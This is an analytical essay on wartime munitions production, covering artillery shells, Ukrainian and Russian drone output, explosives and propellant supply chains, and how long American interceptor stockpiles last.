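The early European figure comes from Olena Abramovych of Radio Svoboda. The later one comes from Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, who said that Europe already produces more than two million shells a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). But only three months earlier, the European Commission (2025) described two million as a goal, and for capacity rather than output. That same month, Polskie Radio's *Europe’s 155mm shell output seen hitting 2 million in 2027* (2025) reported that a Polish newspaper expected Europe to reach two million in 2027. Actual output is therefore probably below Kubilius's figure, but even half that figure would be more than twice the American rate.

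European plans have also started to shrink. In November 2026 the German arms maker Rheinmetall cut its planned output from 1.5 million artillery shells a year to about one million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026). Ukraine is still short of shells. BlackSeaNews reported that Rheinmetall's chief executive said that month Ukrainian factories make over half the shells their army fires, while Ukrainian soldiers described a critical shortage.

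The Russian figure is an estimate from *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts*, by the foreign intelligence service of Estonia, a hostile neighbour. The figure includes 122 mm shells, which are much smaller than 155 mm ones. The agency estimates that Russia made about seven million rounds of artillery ammunition in 2025, including mortar rounds, rockets and tank shells. That is more than 17 times its 2021 output, which implies roughly 400,000 rounds that year. Russia has also imported an estimated five to seven million rounds from Iran and North Korea since 2023.

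In 2022 and 2023 Russia increased output mainly by restarting idle plants, and only later invested heavily in new capacity. Restarting an idle line is far safer than building a new one because the machines have already made the product, but it can't increase output further once all the idle plants are running. In *Russia’s munitions race will be decided by the slowest layer*, Cazalet (2026) expects Russia's output, like America's, to be limited by the slowest part of its industry.

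### Was automation to blame?

In December 2022 Congress let the Pentagon skip competitive bidding for work related to Ukraine, and lifted limits on contracts that let a company start before the terms are final. The Army used both exemptions at the Mesquite plant. ProPublica argues that the usual safeguards might have exposed the plant's flaws before the Army committed itself. Officials at the Scranton plant told inspectors they were worried about the lack of competition for the Mesquite contract, though the Army's contracting command replied that no one had raised concerns with it at the time.

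However, contracting alone cannot explain an output of zero. Defense Daily's *Army Details Recent Deals To ‘Significantly Increase’ 155mm Artillery Shell Production* reports that IMT also received a contract for M795 bodies without competition in November 2022. Its Canadian plant was making about 10,000 a month by March 2026, though IMT had the easier job of expanding an existing plant. The choice of company doesn't explain the result either, because General Dynamics met its target at Wilkes-Barre. *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility* (Chambers, 2025) reports that the Army awarded a $635 million shell complex in Iowa on similar terms, but the award was too recent for the plant's output to be a test.

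Robots also do much of the hot work at Scranton, according to the local television station WNEP, so robots as such were not the problem. Unlike the other plants, Mesquite relied on a central process that nobody had shown to work on this shell and this steel. The Army bought three such lines without a trial because contracting was loose, and they produced so little because the machines were unproven. Poor management and a badly built plant reduced output further, but with only one plant to study, it is impossible to say by how much.

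The Army's gamble could still have been reasonable if the odds were good. Suppose an unproven line saves s months when it works and costs d months when it fails. It saves time on average only if its chance of working is higher than

d / (s + d).

If success would save six months and failure would lose 18, the line needs a better than 75% chance of working to save time on average. These numbers are illustrative, but the Army ordered its lines without the evidence to judge whether the odds were close to that. It could also have reduced the risk by buying one Repkon line and two traditional ones. Traditional machines did not guarantee speed, as Scranton's shortfall of 20,000 shell bodies shows, but they were known to make the shell.

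Better AI would have solved some of Mesquite's problems. It might have stopped the robot arms from hitting things and diagnosed faults sooner, but it could not have predicted exactly how M795 steel would behave in a machine designed for another shell. People or robots would still have had to run the trials, scrap the failures and adjust the process. A country that plans to use new machines to increase production quickly in wartime therefore needs to show before the war that they can make the exact product. Mesquite's trials began only after the emergency had started, and production will start more than four years after the first contract, if the new schedule holds. Ford's Willow Run plant, despite its troubles, finished its first bomber 17 months after breaking ground.

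The rebuilt plant will try automation again, this time with AI software from Deterrence. Cushman's *GD–OTS teams with Deterrence to bring AI to manufacturing facilities* reports that a General Dynamics executive told Janes the company wanted proven software to add to its own manufacturing expertise. "Proven" may overstate Deterrence's record, since the company is three years old and has never held a Pentagon contract. But the risk is smaller this time, because even if the software disappoints, the plant will have the kind of machines that already make M795 bodies at Scranton.

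## How did drones come to be made by the million?

Ukraine turned to small attack drones partly because it was short of shells. The most common type is the FPV (first-person view) drone, which usually has four propellers and a small warhead. The pilot uses the view from the drone's camera to steer it into the target. Both armies began using FPV drones in late 2022, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* estimates that Ukraine built at most 5,000 that year and about 3 million in 2025. American output of 155 mm shells, by comparison, rose about two and a half times between early 2022 and early 2026.

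### How many drones Ukraine builds

Published figures for Ukraine mix up capacity (what factories could make), output (what they do make) and deliveries (what the army receives). They also differ in which drones they cover.

| Period | Drones | Types | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 | all | output |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | all | output |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | all | output |
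| 2026 | 7 million | all | government plan |
| Early 2026 | over 8 million a year | FPV only | capacity |
| 2026 | 8–9 million | FPV only | a soldier's estimate of output |
| 2026 | 10 million a year | all | president's claim, capacity or output |

The first four figures come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The capacity figure is from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and will make 20 million, but TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026) also describes the 10 million as capacity.

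Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave the latest estimate in late November. He expects Ukraine to produce 8 to 9 million FPV drones this year, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones or interceptors, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*.

In October the defence ministry said that deliveries of FPV drones had grown almost 3.7 times and that its procurement agency had already ordered 54 percent more of them than in all of 2025, RBC-Ukraine reported. The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, misstates this announcement in two ways. Growth of 3.7 times is an increase of 270 percent, and the ministry was describing deliveries, not production. Deliveries can grow faster than production if the agency buys a larger share of what factories make. Output in 2026 has probably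 passed the planned 7 million, but there is no official count.

Even millions of drones may not be enough for Ukraine. The Center for Eastern Studies, a Polish institute, estimated in October 2025 that a Ukrainian brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500.

### Why drones scaled faster than shells

An FPV drone is a light frame with four electric motors, a battery and a few small circuit boards. Speed controllers regulate the motors, and a flight controller with motion sensors keeps the drone stable. A camera and transmitter send video to the pilot, and a radio receiver picks up the pilot's commands. Hobbyists were already using nearly all of these parts, apart from the warhead, for racing and filming. A small workshop can assemble the parts with soldering irons and hand tools, while making the body of an artillery shell requires heavy presses, furnaces and precise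 machining.

Defects also matter less in drones than in shells. A faulty FPV drone usually wastes only the $300 to $400 it cost, while a faulty shell can burst in the gun and kill the crew, so plants test every shell body.

More than 160 Ukrainian companies make FPV drones, and private firms account for about 90 percent of output. The state mostly buys from competing firms and lets each decide how to build its drones. One firm's failed design therefore harms drone production far less than the Mesquite plant's failure harmed American shell production.

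Engineers work alongside combat units and can get an improved drone to the front within weeks. Units also influence what the state buys, because they earn points for each confirmed strike and can spend them on drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in an online market, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026). Soldiers also do some of the factories' work. Just Security reports that some brigades rework up to half the drones they receive before using them, work that output figures do not show.

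Ukraine still imports many of the parts for its drones. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, estimated how much of the demand domestic firms could meet in late 2025, according to Euromaidan Press.

| Part | Share made in Ukraine |
|---|---|
| Control radios | 70% |
| Analogue video transmitters | 55% |
| Flight controllers | 25% |
| Thermal cameras | 14% |
| Electric motors | 14% |

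China supplies much of the rest, and nearly 89 percent of Ukrainian drone makers depend on Chinese components. Ukraine made enough motors for only about one in seven of its drones. Like the car makers that built bombers in the Second World War, Ukraine's drone makers could expand quickly because a civilian industry already existed. But much of the industry they relied on was in China, which has been tightening controls on exports of parts since 2023.

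### Interceptor drones

Ukraine also builds drones to destroy other drones, mainly Russia's Shaheds, which are long-range attack drones of Iranian design that cost up to $50,000 each. Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones in 2025. The American Patriot system can shoot them down, but each of its missiles costs more than $3 million. Lockheed Martin made only about 600 of the most advanced type that year, and at that rate it would need about 90 years to make one for each drone Russia launched in 2025.

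The Sting, an interceptor drone made by the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, costs about $2,500. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones of all types in 2025, and they succeed in more than 60 percent of missions, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine. If the Sting matches that rate and each mission uses one drone, shooting down a Shahed costs about $4,200 ($2,500 / 0.6). By early 2026 Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day, and in February interceptors accounted for 70 percent of the Shaheds shot down around Kyiv.

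On these figures, destroying a Shahed with a Patriot missile costs about 700 times as much as with interceptor drones, even if the Patriot never misses. The council claims a saving of only "over 25 times", so it may be comparing the drones with cheaper Western missiles. Patriots can also stop ballistic missiles, which are far too fast for a propeller-driven drone to catch. Using interceptor drones against Shaheds leaves more Patriots for targets that cheaper weapons can't stop.

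Russia has responded with faster drones. In November Ukraine's prime minister said Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones that month (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). Ukraine is developing jet interceptors to catch them, but RBC-Ukraine reports that they are hard to mass-produce, partly because they need expensive engines that Ukraine mostly buys abroad.

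### Russia's output

Most figures for Russian production come from Ukrainian officials. In May, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, cited intelligence that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, along with 7.8 million warheads for various types of drones (Romanenko, 2026, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*). Ukraine's General Staff said the drone figure was 3 million more than the year before (RBC-Ukraine, 2026, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*). That implies Russia made roughly 4.3 million in 2025, more than Ukraine did.

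The plan requires growth of about 70 percent, which official Russian statistics make look feasible. Ukrainian News (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Russian drone production grew by an average of 68 percent in 2025 and in April 2026 was 117 percent higher than a year earlier. But these statistics cover drones and related systems generally, so FPV production could have grown more slowly.

Syrskyi, Ukraine's top commander, said in January that Russia was making 404 Shahed-type drones a day and aimed to reach 1,000, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine’s top commander says Russia plans big boost in drone production* (2026). At 404 a day, Russia would make about 147,000 a year, almost three times the number it launched in 2025. Kubilius, the EU defence commissioner, expects Russia to be able to use about 20 million drones of all kinds against Ukraine in 2027, according to Ukrinform's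 *Наступного року РФ може використати проти України близько 20 мільйонів дронів*.

### The American attempt to do without Chinese parts

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program is trying to build a drone industry like Ukraine's, but without Chinese suppliers. *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, West and Metz's (2026) Senate testimony from February, sets out a plan to spend $1.1 billion on more than 200,000 one-way attack drones by January 2028. Companies compete in four rounds called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly their drones and the best performers win orders. The plan was for orders to grow with each round while prices and the number of winners fell.

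The first order was supposed to be 30,000 drones for about $150 million, or $5,000 each, which is at least 12 times the Ukrainian price. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) describes American costs as approaching those in Ukraine and Russia, but the planned prices do not show this yet.

By June the Pentagon had ordered only 20,000 drones, partly because the third-placed company had no contract yet, according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones*. By 25 August it had ordered 22,320 and received 13,440, or 60 percent. Ukraine built about that many every 30 hours in 2025. All the Pentagon's drones were due within four and a half months, but after more than five months only three of the 11 companies had finished delivering. The Pentagon had not formally accepted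 any drones from three companies, one of which had finished delivering.

Inside Unmanned Systems blames a shortage of parts that comply with American defence law, which bars the military from using many Chinese components. Sensors, motors, batteries, computer chips, speed controllers and navigation systems were scarce. Program officials had expected the shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade suppliers to expand. The government is also lending $800 million to Performance Drone Works, an Alabama company, to make parts, and the Army is trying to set up its own production.

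American industry started with little capacity. *Small Unmanned Aerial Systems Production by the Millions* (Gonzalez, Rhodes and Bert, 2025) found that the largest drone maker on the Pentagon's approved list could build only 4,000 drones a month. The program is a poor guide to what the United States could do in a major war, when it could spend far more and might relax its rules on parts. But it does show that production can't grow quickly without the necessary parts, even when there is money and companies are willing to assemble the drones.

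The drones had improved rapidly by the second Gauntlet, held in Colorado in August. All 11 models tested at long distance flew 15 km, whereas only 24 percent of drones in the first round had reached 10 km, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Suppliers will find this order harder to fill because West and Metz expected to exclude Chinese motors and batteries altogether from this round on.

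Those 60,000 will bring total orders to about 82,000, so the last two rounds have to supply almost 120,000 more. The third round is due in early 2027 and the fourth about six months after the third ends. If the final winners deliver as slowly as the first ones did, many of the drones will arrive after January 2028.

### Have drones replaced artillery?

The National Security and Defense Council attributes 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones. Estimates for drones of all kinds are higher. Euromaidan Press (2026) cites a French institute's estimate that drones caused under 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and about 80 percent in 2025. Latvian intelligence puts the drone share of casualties at 70 to 80 percent on both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026).

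Drones probably cause most casualties, but the exact share is unknown. Oklahoma Watch's fact check *Have 70% of casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war been caused by drones* (2026) found that the often-repeated figure of 70 percent came mainly from statements by Ukrainian officials, without verified data behind it. The defence ministry's figure of more than 90 percent is the drones' share of all targets hit, which include vehicles, depots and other drones. By mid-November 2026, Ukrainian drones had hit more than 2 million targets that year, including about 320,000 soldiers killed or badly wounded, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей* (2026). Specialists check these strikes, but the records may be more complete for drones than for artillery or mines, because drones film their targets and units earn points for hits.

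Dividing Firsov's estimate of output by the ministry's figures suggests that Ukraine built about four FPV drones for every target hit and more than 20 for every soldier killed or badly wounded. These ratios are rough because other kinds of drone made some of the hits and not every FPV drone built has flown.

Changes on the battlefield, as well as casualty figures, support the case that drones have replaced artillery. Firsov says that Russian assault groups have shrunk from 30–50 soldiers to 2–4 because drones can chase down almost anyone they spot. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a RUSI study based on visits to Ukrainian units, describes a belt about 30 km deep in which Ukraine can systematically attack Russian forces with drones.

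But Watling also found that Ukraine was using drones to make up for shortages of other weapons and infantry. Relying on fewer kinds of weapon made Ukraine's defence easier to counter, and Russia copied its drone tactics. With too few soldiers to hold the line, Ukraine could not stop small Russian groups from slipping through. Russian units also wait for bad weather, when drones fly less well and their operators see less, to send in faster groups on motorbikes and buggies.

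An FPV drone's small warhead is effective against a person or a vehicle but does much less damage to a deep bunker than a heavy shell or bomb. Russian forces therefore use drones to find Ukrainian positions, then attack them with artillery, rockets and glide bombs as well as FPV drones. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Serhiy Boev, listed extended-range guns among the country's needs and shells among its main spending priorities for 2026. Drones have taken over much of artillery's work near the front, especially in defence, but both armies still need guns.

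Jamming is another weakness, because it can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. One solution is to control the drone through a thin optical fibre that it unwinds as it flies. In late 2025, fibre-guided drones made up 30 to 50 percent of FPV drones in some Russian units, but only about 15 percent of Ukraine's. Jamming also affects guided artillery rockets. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that nearly 70 percent of American GMLRS rockets hit their targets in 2022, but often only about 8 percent did in 2025, as Russian defences and jamming improved.

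Drones go out of date quickly as each side adapts, and Ukrainian units sometimes wait months for equipment that is obsolete when it arrives. Obsolescence works like extra attrition. If Ukraine used up half its stock each month and another 10 percent became obsolete, its 2025 output could sustain a force of about 560,000 drones, rather than about 670,000 without obsolescence.

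## How far do explosives and propellants limit output?

A drone built from hobby parts still needs a warhead, and explosives come from specialised chemical plants, not small workshops. Shells, attack drones and missiles all depend on energetics, the explosives and propellants inside munitions. According to Forecast International's *The Energetics Bottleneck Threatening U.S. Munitions Production*, an explosive detonates, releasing its energy in one violent shock, while a propellant burns, giving off hot gas for long enough to push something.

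An artillery shell needs propellant to fire it and explosive to burst its steel body into fragments. An FPV drone flies on battery power, so it needs only the explosive in its warhead. Most missiles carry an explosive warhead and a solid rocket motor, which is filled with cast propellant. Some interceptors destroy their targets by ramming them, but they still need a motor.

Automating assembly does not reduce the amount of explosive and propellant in each weapon. Making twice as many drones takes twice as much explosive, and only a few plants produce it.

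### RDX and TNT

RDX, the standard filling for American munitions, is more powerful than TNT but easier to set off by accident, so manufacturers mix it with other materials. According to an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, five American plants could make about 119 million pounds (54,000 tonnes) of RDX a year in 1980. By 2006 only the Holston plant in Tennessee was left, and it made less than 7 million pounds (3,200 tonnes). These figures exaggerate the decline because the first is capacity and the second is output. But Holston is still the only American source. Congress funded a backup plant in Louisiana in the late 1980s, which wound down in the 1990s.

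BAE Systems, which runs Holston for the Army, puts the cost of modernising it at more than $1 billion. Work on one new production building there began in January 2022 and was not due to be finished until the summer of 2025. The Army wants to more than double Holston's output of one type of RDX by July 2028. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, considers this unlikely and expects the Army to need outside sources (Minadeo, 2025, *New Army report details foreign reliance in energetics supply chain*).

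A second American source is several years away. IMPO's *Nitradyn Wins Pentagon Contract to Build Explosives Factory in Kentucky* reports that Nitradyn, a company founded in 2025, has a $581 million contract to build a plant in Graham, Kentucky. The plant is due before the end of 2030 and should make about 8 million pounds (3,600 tonnes) a year of IMX-104, a mixture that contains RDX. *US Army plans research center to boost explosives production* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Army also plans an explosives research and manufacturing centre at its Blue Grass depot in Kentucky.

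The United States stopped making TNT in July 1986, apart from a brief restart in 2005, and has since bought most of its TNT from allies. An American subsidiary of Repkon, the Turkish company whose machines failed at Mesquite, is building a new TNT plant, also in Graham.

Europe had seven major TNT plants during the Cold War and now has one, Nitro-Chem in Poland, which makes about 10,000 tonnes a year. Polskie Radio (2025) reported that the plant has agreed to supply 18,000 tonnes for American weapons between 2027 and 2029. That averages 6,000 tonnes a year, about 60 percent of its present output, and it also sells to Germany, Britain, France and Ukraine.

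Nitro-Chem ordered the design of a second production line in March 2026, according to Altair's *Nitro-Chem zwiększy produkcję trotylu* (2026). The line would double the company's output, but not for three to four years. In July, Nitro-Chem signed a letter of intent with BAE Systems for a plant in Britain, as Reuters' *Polish TNT producer Nitro-Chem plans expansion to UK with BAE Systems* reported. Another Polish company has won public support for a line that would make RDX, according to Nitroerg's *New production line for PETN and RDX with public support* (2026).

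Russia has been building a large new explosives line near Biysk in Siberia. Tsvetkova, Nikolskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Russia building major new explosives facility as Ukraine war drags on*, describe the project using procurement documents and satellite images. The planned capacity is 6,000 tonnes a year, and the budget is 15.5 billion roubles, about $189 million. The product is probably RDX, though most of the experts they consulted could not rule out HMX, a similar explosive.

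Work at Biysk was supposed to start in 2023 and finish by the end of 2025. By March 2025, all 20 planned buildings were at some stage of construction or renovation, but late plans had put the work six months behind. It is unclear whether the line is now running. An earlier, smaller project at the same site failed an environmental review in 2021.

### Explosives for ten million drones

Volodymyr Zelensky's figure for Ukraine is 10 million drones a year. If N drones each carry m kilograms of explosive, they need

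N × m / 1,000 tonnes.

The weight of explosive each drone carries varies with the target, but one kilogram is a convenient assumption. Ten million drones would then need 10,000 tonnes, which is Nitro-Chem's entire output. They would need 5,000 tonnes at half a kilogram each, or 20,000 tonnes at two kilograms.

| Plant | Product | Tonnes a year | Drones it could arm at 1 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
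| Nitro-Chem, Poland | TNT | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Biysk, Russia (planned) | probably RDX | 6,000 | 6 million |
| Graham, Kentucky (due by end of 2030) | IMX-104 | 3,600 | 3.6 million |
| Holston, Tennessee (2006 output) | RDX | under 3,200 | under 3.2 million |

Artillery needs explosive on a similar scale. Tsvetkova and colleagues calculate that 6,000 tonnes would fill 1.28 million shells of a common Russian 152 mm type, at about 4.7 kg each. Ten million drones carrying one kilogram each would use as much explosive as 2.1 million of those shells. Russia made an estimated 3.4 million howitzer shells of various sizes in 2025, so a country that can supply artillery on that scale should be able to arm ten million small drones.

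Larger drones each need much more explosive. In January, Russia was making Shahed-type drones at a rate of about 147,000 a year. If each carried 50 kg of explosive, a year's output would need about 7,400 tonnes, almost three-quarters as much as the ten million small drones.

Explosives would limit output much more if drone production grew as fast as some writers on AI expect. If production doubled every year for three years, ten million drones would become 80 million and need 80,000 tonnes of explosives, eight times what Nitro-Chem makes now. Nitro-Chem could at best double its output in that time.

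AI could reduce the demand for explosives by making drones more accurate. Ukraine builds roughly four FPV drones for every target it hits. If better guidance cut that to two, it would halve the explosive used per hit without requiring new chemical plants.

### Nitrocellulose

The propellant that fires a shell usually contains nitrocellulose, which is made from plant fibre, traditionally cotton. Forecast International describes the Army's Radford plant in Virginia as the only American producer of nitrocellulose. But the Army report that Minadeo obtained states that no American plant makes Grade A nitrocellulose, which some artillery propellants need. Both claims can be true if Radford makes only other grades. A new facility at Radford is due to reach full capability in late 2030. The Army depends on a single German company for nitroguanidine, another ingredient of the same propellants.

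Russia used to depend almost entirely on cotton from Central Asia. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service thinks Russia has very probably replaced part of this supply with Russian wood and flax. But Russian imports of cotton pulp still rose from 2,460 tonnes in 2021 to 7,722 in 2023, according to trade figures from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute.

Nitric acid may now be the bigger problem. The Estonian agency reports that two plants make nearly all the concentrated acid available to Russia's explosives industry, and that trouble at either could interrupt ammunition production across the country. The EU has not sanctioned their owners, which also make fertiliser.

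### Ammonium perchlorate and rocket motors

Ammonium perchlorate supplies the oxygen that solid rocket propellant needs to burn. Its main American producer is American Pacific (AMPAC) in Cedar City, Utah. The company is spending $100 million on a third production line that should raise its capacity by more than half, according to Utah Business (2026). AMPAC is copying its existing lines down to the piping, because small differences in the particles can change how a propellant performs.

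*Rocket fuel* (Roaten) reported that the Pentagon told Janes there were two American suppliers of ammonium perchlorate after a laboratory qualified Northrop Grumman's product in 2021, although many accounts call AMPAC the only one. *The American Missile Crisis* (Burch, Harrison and Luzsicza, 2026) found that Northrop was still working towards operational capacity in April 2026, almost nine years after the Army first asked industry about a second source.

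In May 1988 an explosion in Nevada destroyed one of the two US perchlorate plants, killing two people and injuring 372. *Solid Rocket Motors* (1988), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, says an advisory group expected supplies to last through May 1989. If production did not resume that year, the group expected a shortfall of 14 million pounds.

The number of companies that turn perchlorate into rocket motors has also fallen. Six American companies made solid rocket motors in 1995 and two in 2017, according to Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch*. GAO's *Solid Rocket Motors* cites an estimate that the number of firms supplying motor makers with materials and parts fell from 5,000 to 1,000 over 20 years. The end of the space shuttle programme in 2011 also cut yearly demand for propellant from 20 million pounds to 5 million.

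The two surviving American suppliers of rocket motors, now part of Northrop Grumman and L3Harris, are expanding. Northrop plans to raise output from 13,000 motors a year to more than 25,000 by 2029, according to *Northrop Grumman нарастит выпуск ракетных двигателей в США вдвое к 2029 году* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Reuters reported that Anduril, a defence start-up, said in August 2025 that it had become the third American supplier. Ursa Major, X-Bow and several others are also trying to enter the market.

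In *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Rumbaugh and Karako argue that sharp swings in orders and government buying that has favored low cost over spare capacity hold this expansion back. The Pentagon also usually buys finished missiles, so it knows little about the companies that make the parts. Many newcomers have yet to show that they can produce motors in large lots, according to SpaceNews' account of the report, *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck*. Raytheon, Ursa Major and X-Bow sponsored the report, and all three would benefit from the steady orders it recommends.

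New motor makers add little output if they all depend on the same suppliers. L3Harris's chief executive, Chris Kubasik, said that a third or fourth company would have to "get to the back of the line" for nozzles, igniters and cases. He has an interest in discouraging competitors, but the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann (2026) raises the same issue in *Slow Burn*, arguing that whether the newcomers diversify supply depends partly on whose supply chains they join.

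Some shortages of parts can ease quickly. After L3Harris paid for tooling at a supplier of motor cases, the supplier's monthly output rose by 1,000 percent. The Department of War (2026) has put $191 million into nine projects, mostly for parts such as nozzles, cases and insulation. Shortages of chemicals take longer to ease. Helicon, a small company in Florida, wants to become the second supplier of a binder used in most solid rocket motors. It expects this to take 18 months to two years once it has the money, but a promised $15 million Pentagon contract stalled.

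China seems to have perchlorate to spare. Burch and colleagues report that China makes its own and has shipped thousands of tons of a related chemical, sodium perchlorate, to Iran since 2025. China also has a large chemical industry to draw on, which makes close to a third of the world's ammonia, the raw material for nitric acid. Its capacity to make military explosives is not publicly known, and fertiliser plants can't simply switch to making RDX.

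### What AI and automation could speed up

Burch and colleagues estimate that a new perchlorate plant would take more than a year to approve and about a decade to build. They write for an investor's research arm and favour liquid-fuelled missiles, which need no perchlorate. Still, Northrop's slow progress supports their view that new supply takes years. But the replacement for the plant that exploded in 1988 was running in about a year to 18 months. The city and county rushed the permits, and the government guaranteed minimum purchases for seven years. Much of the estimated decade is therefore probably due to peacetime rules and weak demand, which a government could change in an emergency.

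AI could prepare designs and permit applications much faster, though officials would still have to approve them. It could do less to reduce safety distances. American rules require explosives buildings to stand apart from inhabited ones, often by several thousand feet, and the distance grows with the amount of explosive inside. A plant without workers could perhaps place some of its buildings closer together, but it would still have to protect its neighbours and keep one explosion from setting off another.

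Automation could help most with the dangerous work. In October 2025 an explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems in Tennessee, a supplier to several rocket-motor makers, killed 16 people. Voyager Technologies says its new motor plant in Colorado will automate steps that used to bring workers close to energetic materials. Robots would save lives and could work more shifts, but an explosion would still destroy the building and interrupt supply.

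Propellant also has to cure inside the motor for several days, and Breaking Defense's *Fixing the Achilles’ heel of air-and-missile defense with solid rocket motors* (2026) reports that manufacturers cannot easily speed up curing or skip the inspections that follow. Curing time sets a minimum for how long each motor takes, but it does not cap the industry's output, because a company that builds twice as many curing bays can cure twice as many motors at once. AI might shorten inspections by finding flaws in scans more quickly.

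Qualification, the testing that proves a new material or motor is safe and reliable, is harder to shorten. A propellant may have 10 to 12 finely balanced ingredients. If the supplier of one closes, the manufacturer may have to requalify the propellant, then the motor and possibly the whole missile. New designs at Northrop now reach qualification testing in 12 to 18 months, while some used to take three years, according to ISS Tracker's *Northrop Grumman says industry ready to scale solid rocket production*. AI could shorten this stage further by predicting which formulas will fail, leaving fewer to test. Engineers would still have to fire real motors, including some exposed to heat, cold and vibration.

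Better technology won't make a government place steady orders. In August, Northrop Grumman signed agreements worth more than $3 billion to speed up production of interceptor parts over several years, which gives it a reason to invest (Northrop Grumman, 2026). Robots could at least make it cheaper to keep spare capacity between wars. A plant that lays off specialists when orders fall loses skills that take years to rebuild, but it could move robots to other work and keep their software for the next emergency.

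## Do missiles stored before a war matter more than those built during it?

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026 and lasted 39 days before a ceasefire in April. *Arsenal of Procrastination* (Ruhe and Cicurel, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank JINSA, estimates that American forces fired about 1,200 Patriot interceptors in that time, just over half their stock. At their normal rate, American factories build about 70 in 39 days. For missiles this complex, the stockpile matters more than wartime production for roughly the first two years of a war, because new orders take at least that long to arrive.

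### How long a stockpile lasts

If a country starts with S missiles, uses C a day and builds P a day, its stockpile lasts

S / (C − P)

days. If it builds as many as it uses, the stockpile never runs out.

The United States had about 2,300 Patriot interceptors before the war and fired about 30.8 a day. Normal output, with one eight-hour shift five days a week, is 650 a year, or 1.8 a day. If the fighting had gone on at the same rate, and the United States had kept everything it built, the stock would have lasted

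2,300 / (30.8 − 1.8) ≈ 79 days.

With no production at all it would have lasted 75 days. Tripling output to 2,000 a year from the first day of the war would have stretched it only to 91 days, while firing half as many interceptors would have stretched it to 169. Saving interceptors therefore helps far more than building them faster. The US Army did some of this by buying 13,000 Merops interceptor drones, at under $10,000 each, to use against Iran's Shaheds, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*

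A production increase also starts late. If extra output arrives only after a lead time L, the stock has to last until then, so it must be at least

(C − P) × L.

CSIS puts the manufacturing lead time for the main American missiles and interceptors at 25 to 51 months. If American forces kept firing at the rate of the Iran war, they would use about 22,000 Patriot interceptors in 25 months, nearly ten times the pre-war stock. That stock would last 25 months only if they fired fewer than five a day.

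Armies fire more slowly as their stocks run down. In 1952 the US Army told its units in Korea to ration ammunition, and during the Kosovo war of 1999 the Pentagon converted nuclear cruise missiles to carry conventional warheads. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025), a National Defense University study, describes both cases. Rationing makes a stockpile last longer but leaves some targets unhit or undefended.

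### What the Iran war used

The exact numbers are secret, so the figures here are CSIS estimates. *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) reports most of them, and the JASSM estimate comes from CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. Percentages are shares of the pre-war stock.

| Weapon | Purpose | CSIS | Ruhe and Cicurel |
|---|---|---|---|
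| Patriot | interceptor | 1,060–1,430 (45–61%) | 1,200 (52%) |
| THAAD | high-altitude interceptor | 190–290 (53–81%) | 200 (52%) |
| Tomahawk | long-range cruise missile | at least 1,000 (about a third) | 850 (27%) |
| JASSM | air-launched cruise missile | about a third | 1,100 (42%), extended-range version only |
| Precision Strike Missile | ground-launched ballistic missile | about 45% | – |

Virginia Burger of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gives lower estimates in *The American Military's Center of Gravity* (2026). Her middle estimate is 553 Tomahawks in about a month, and her percentages imply a range of roughly 340 to 820. For Patriots, her middle estimate is $1.43 billion, or around 310 interceptors at about $4.6 million each. She based her estimates on public counts and assumptions about military planning. Ruhe and Cicurel took their Patriot figure from a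 New York Times report that drew on Pentagon sources, so theirs is probably more accurate.

Burger also calculates that the war used 478 percent as many Tomahawks as were delivered since 2022. The table's figure is 27 percent because it compares use with the whole stockpile, which includes missiles bought over several decades.

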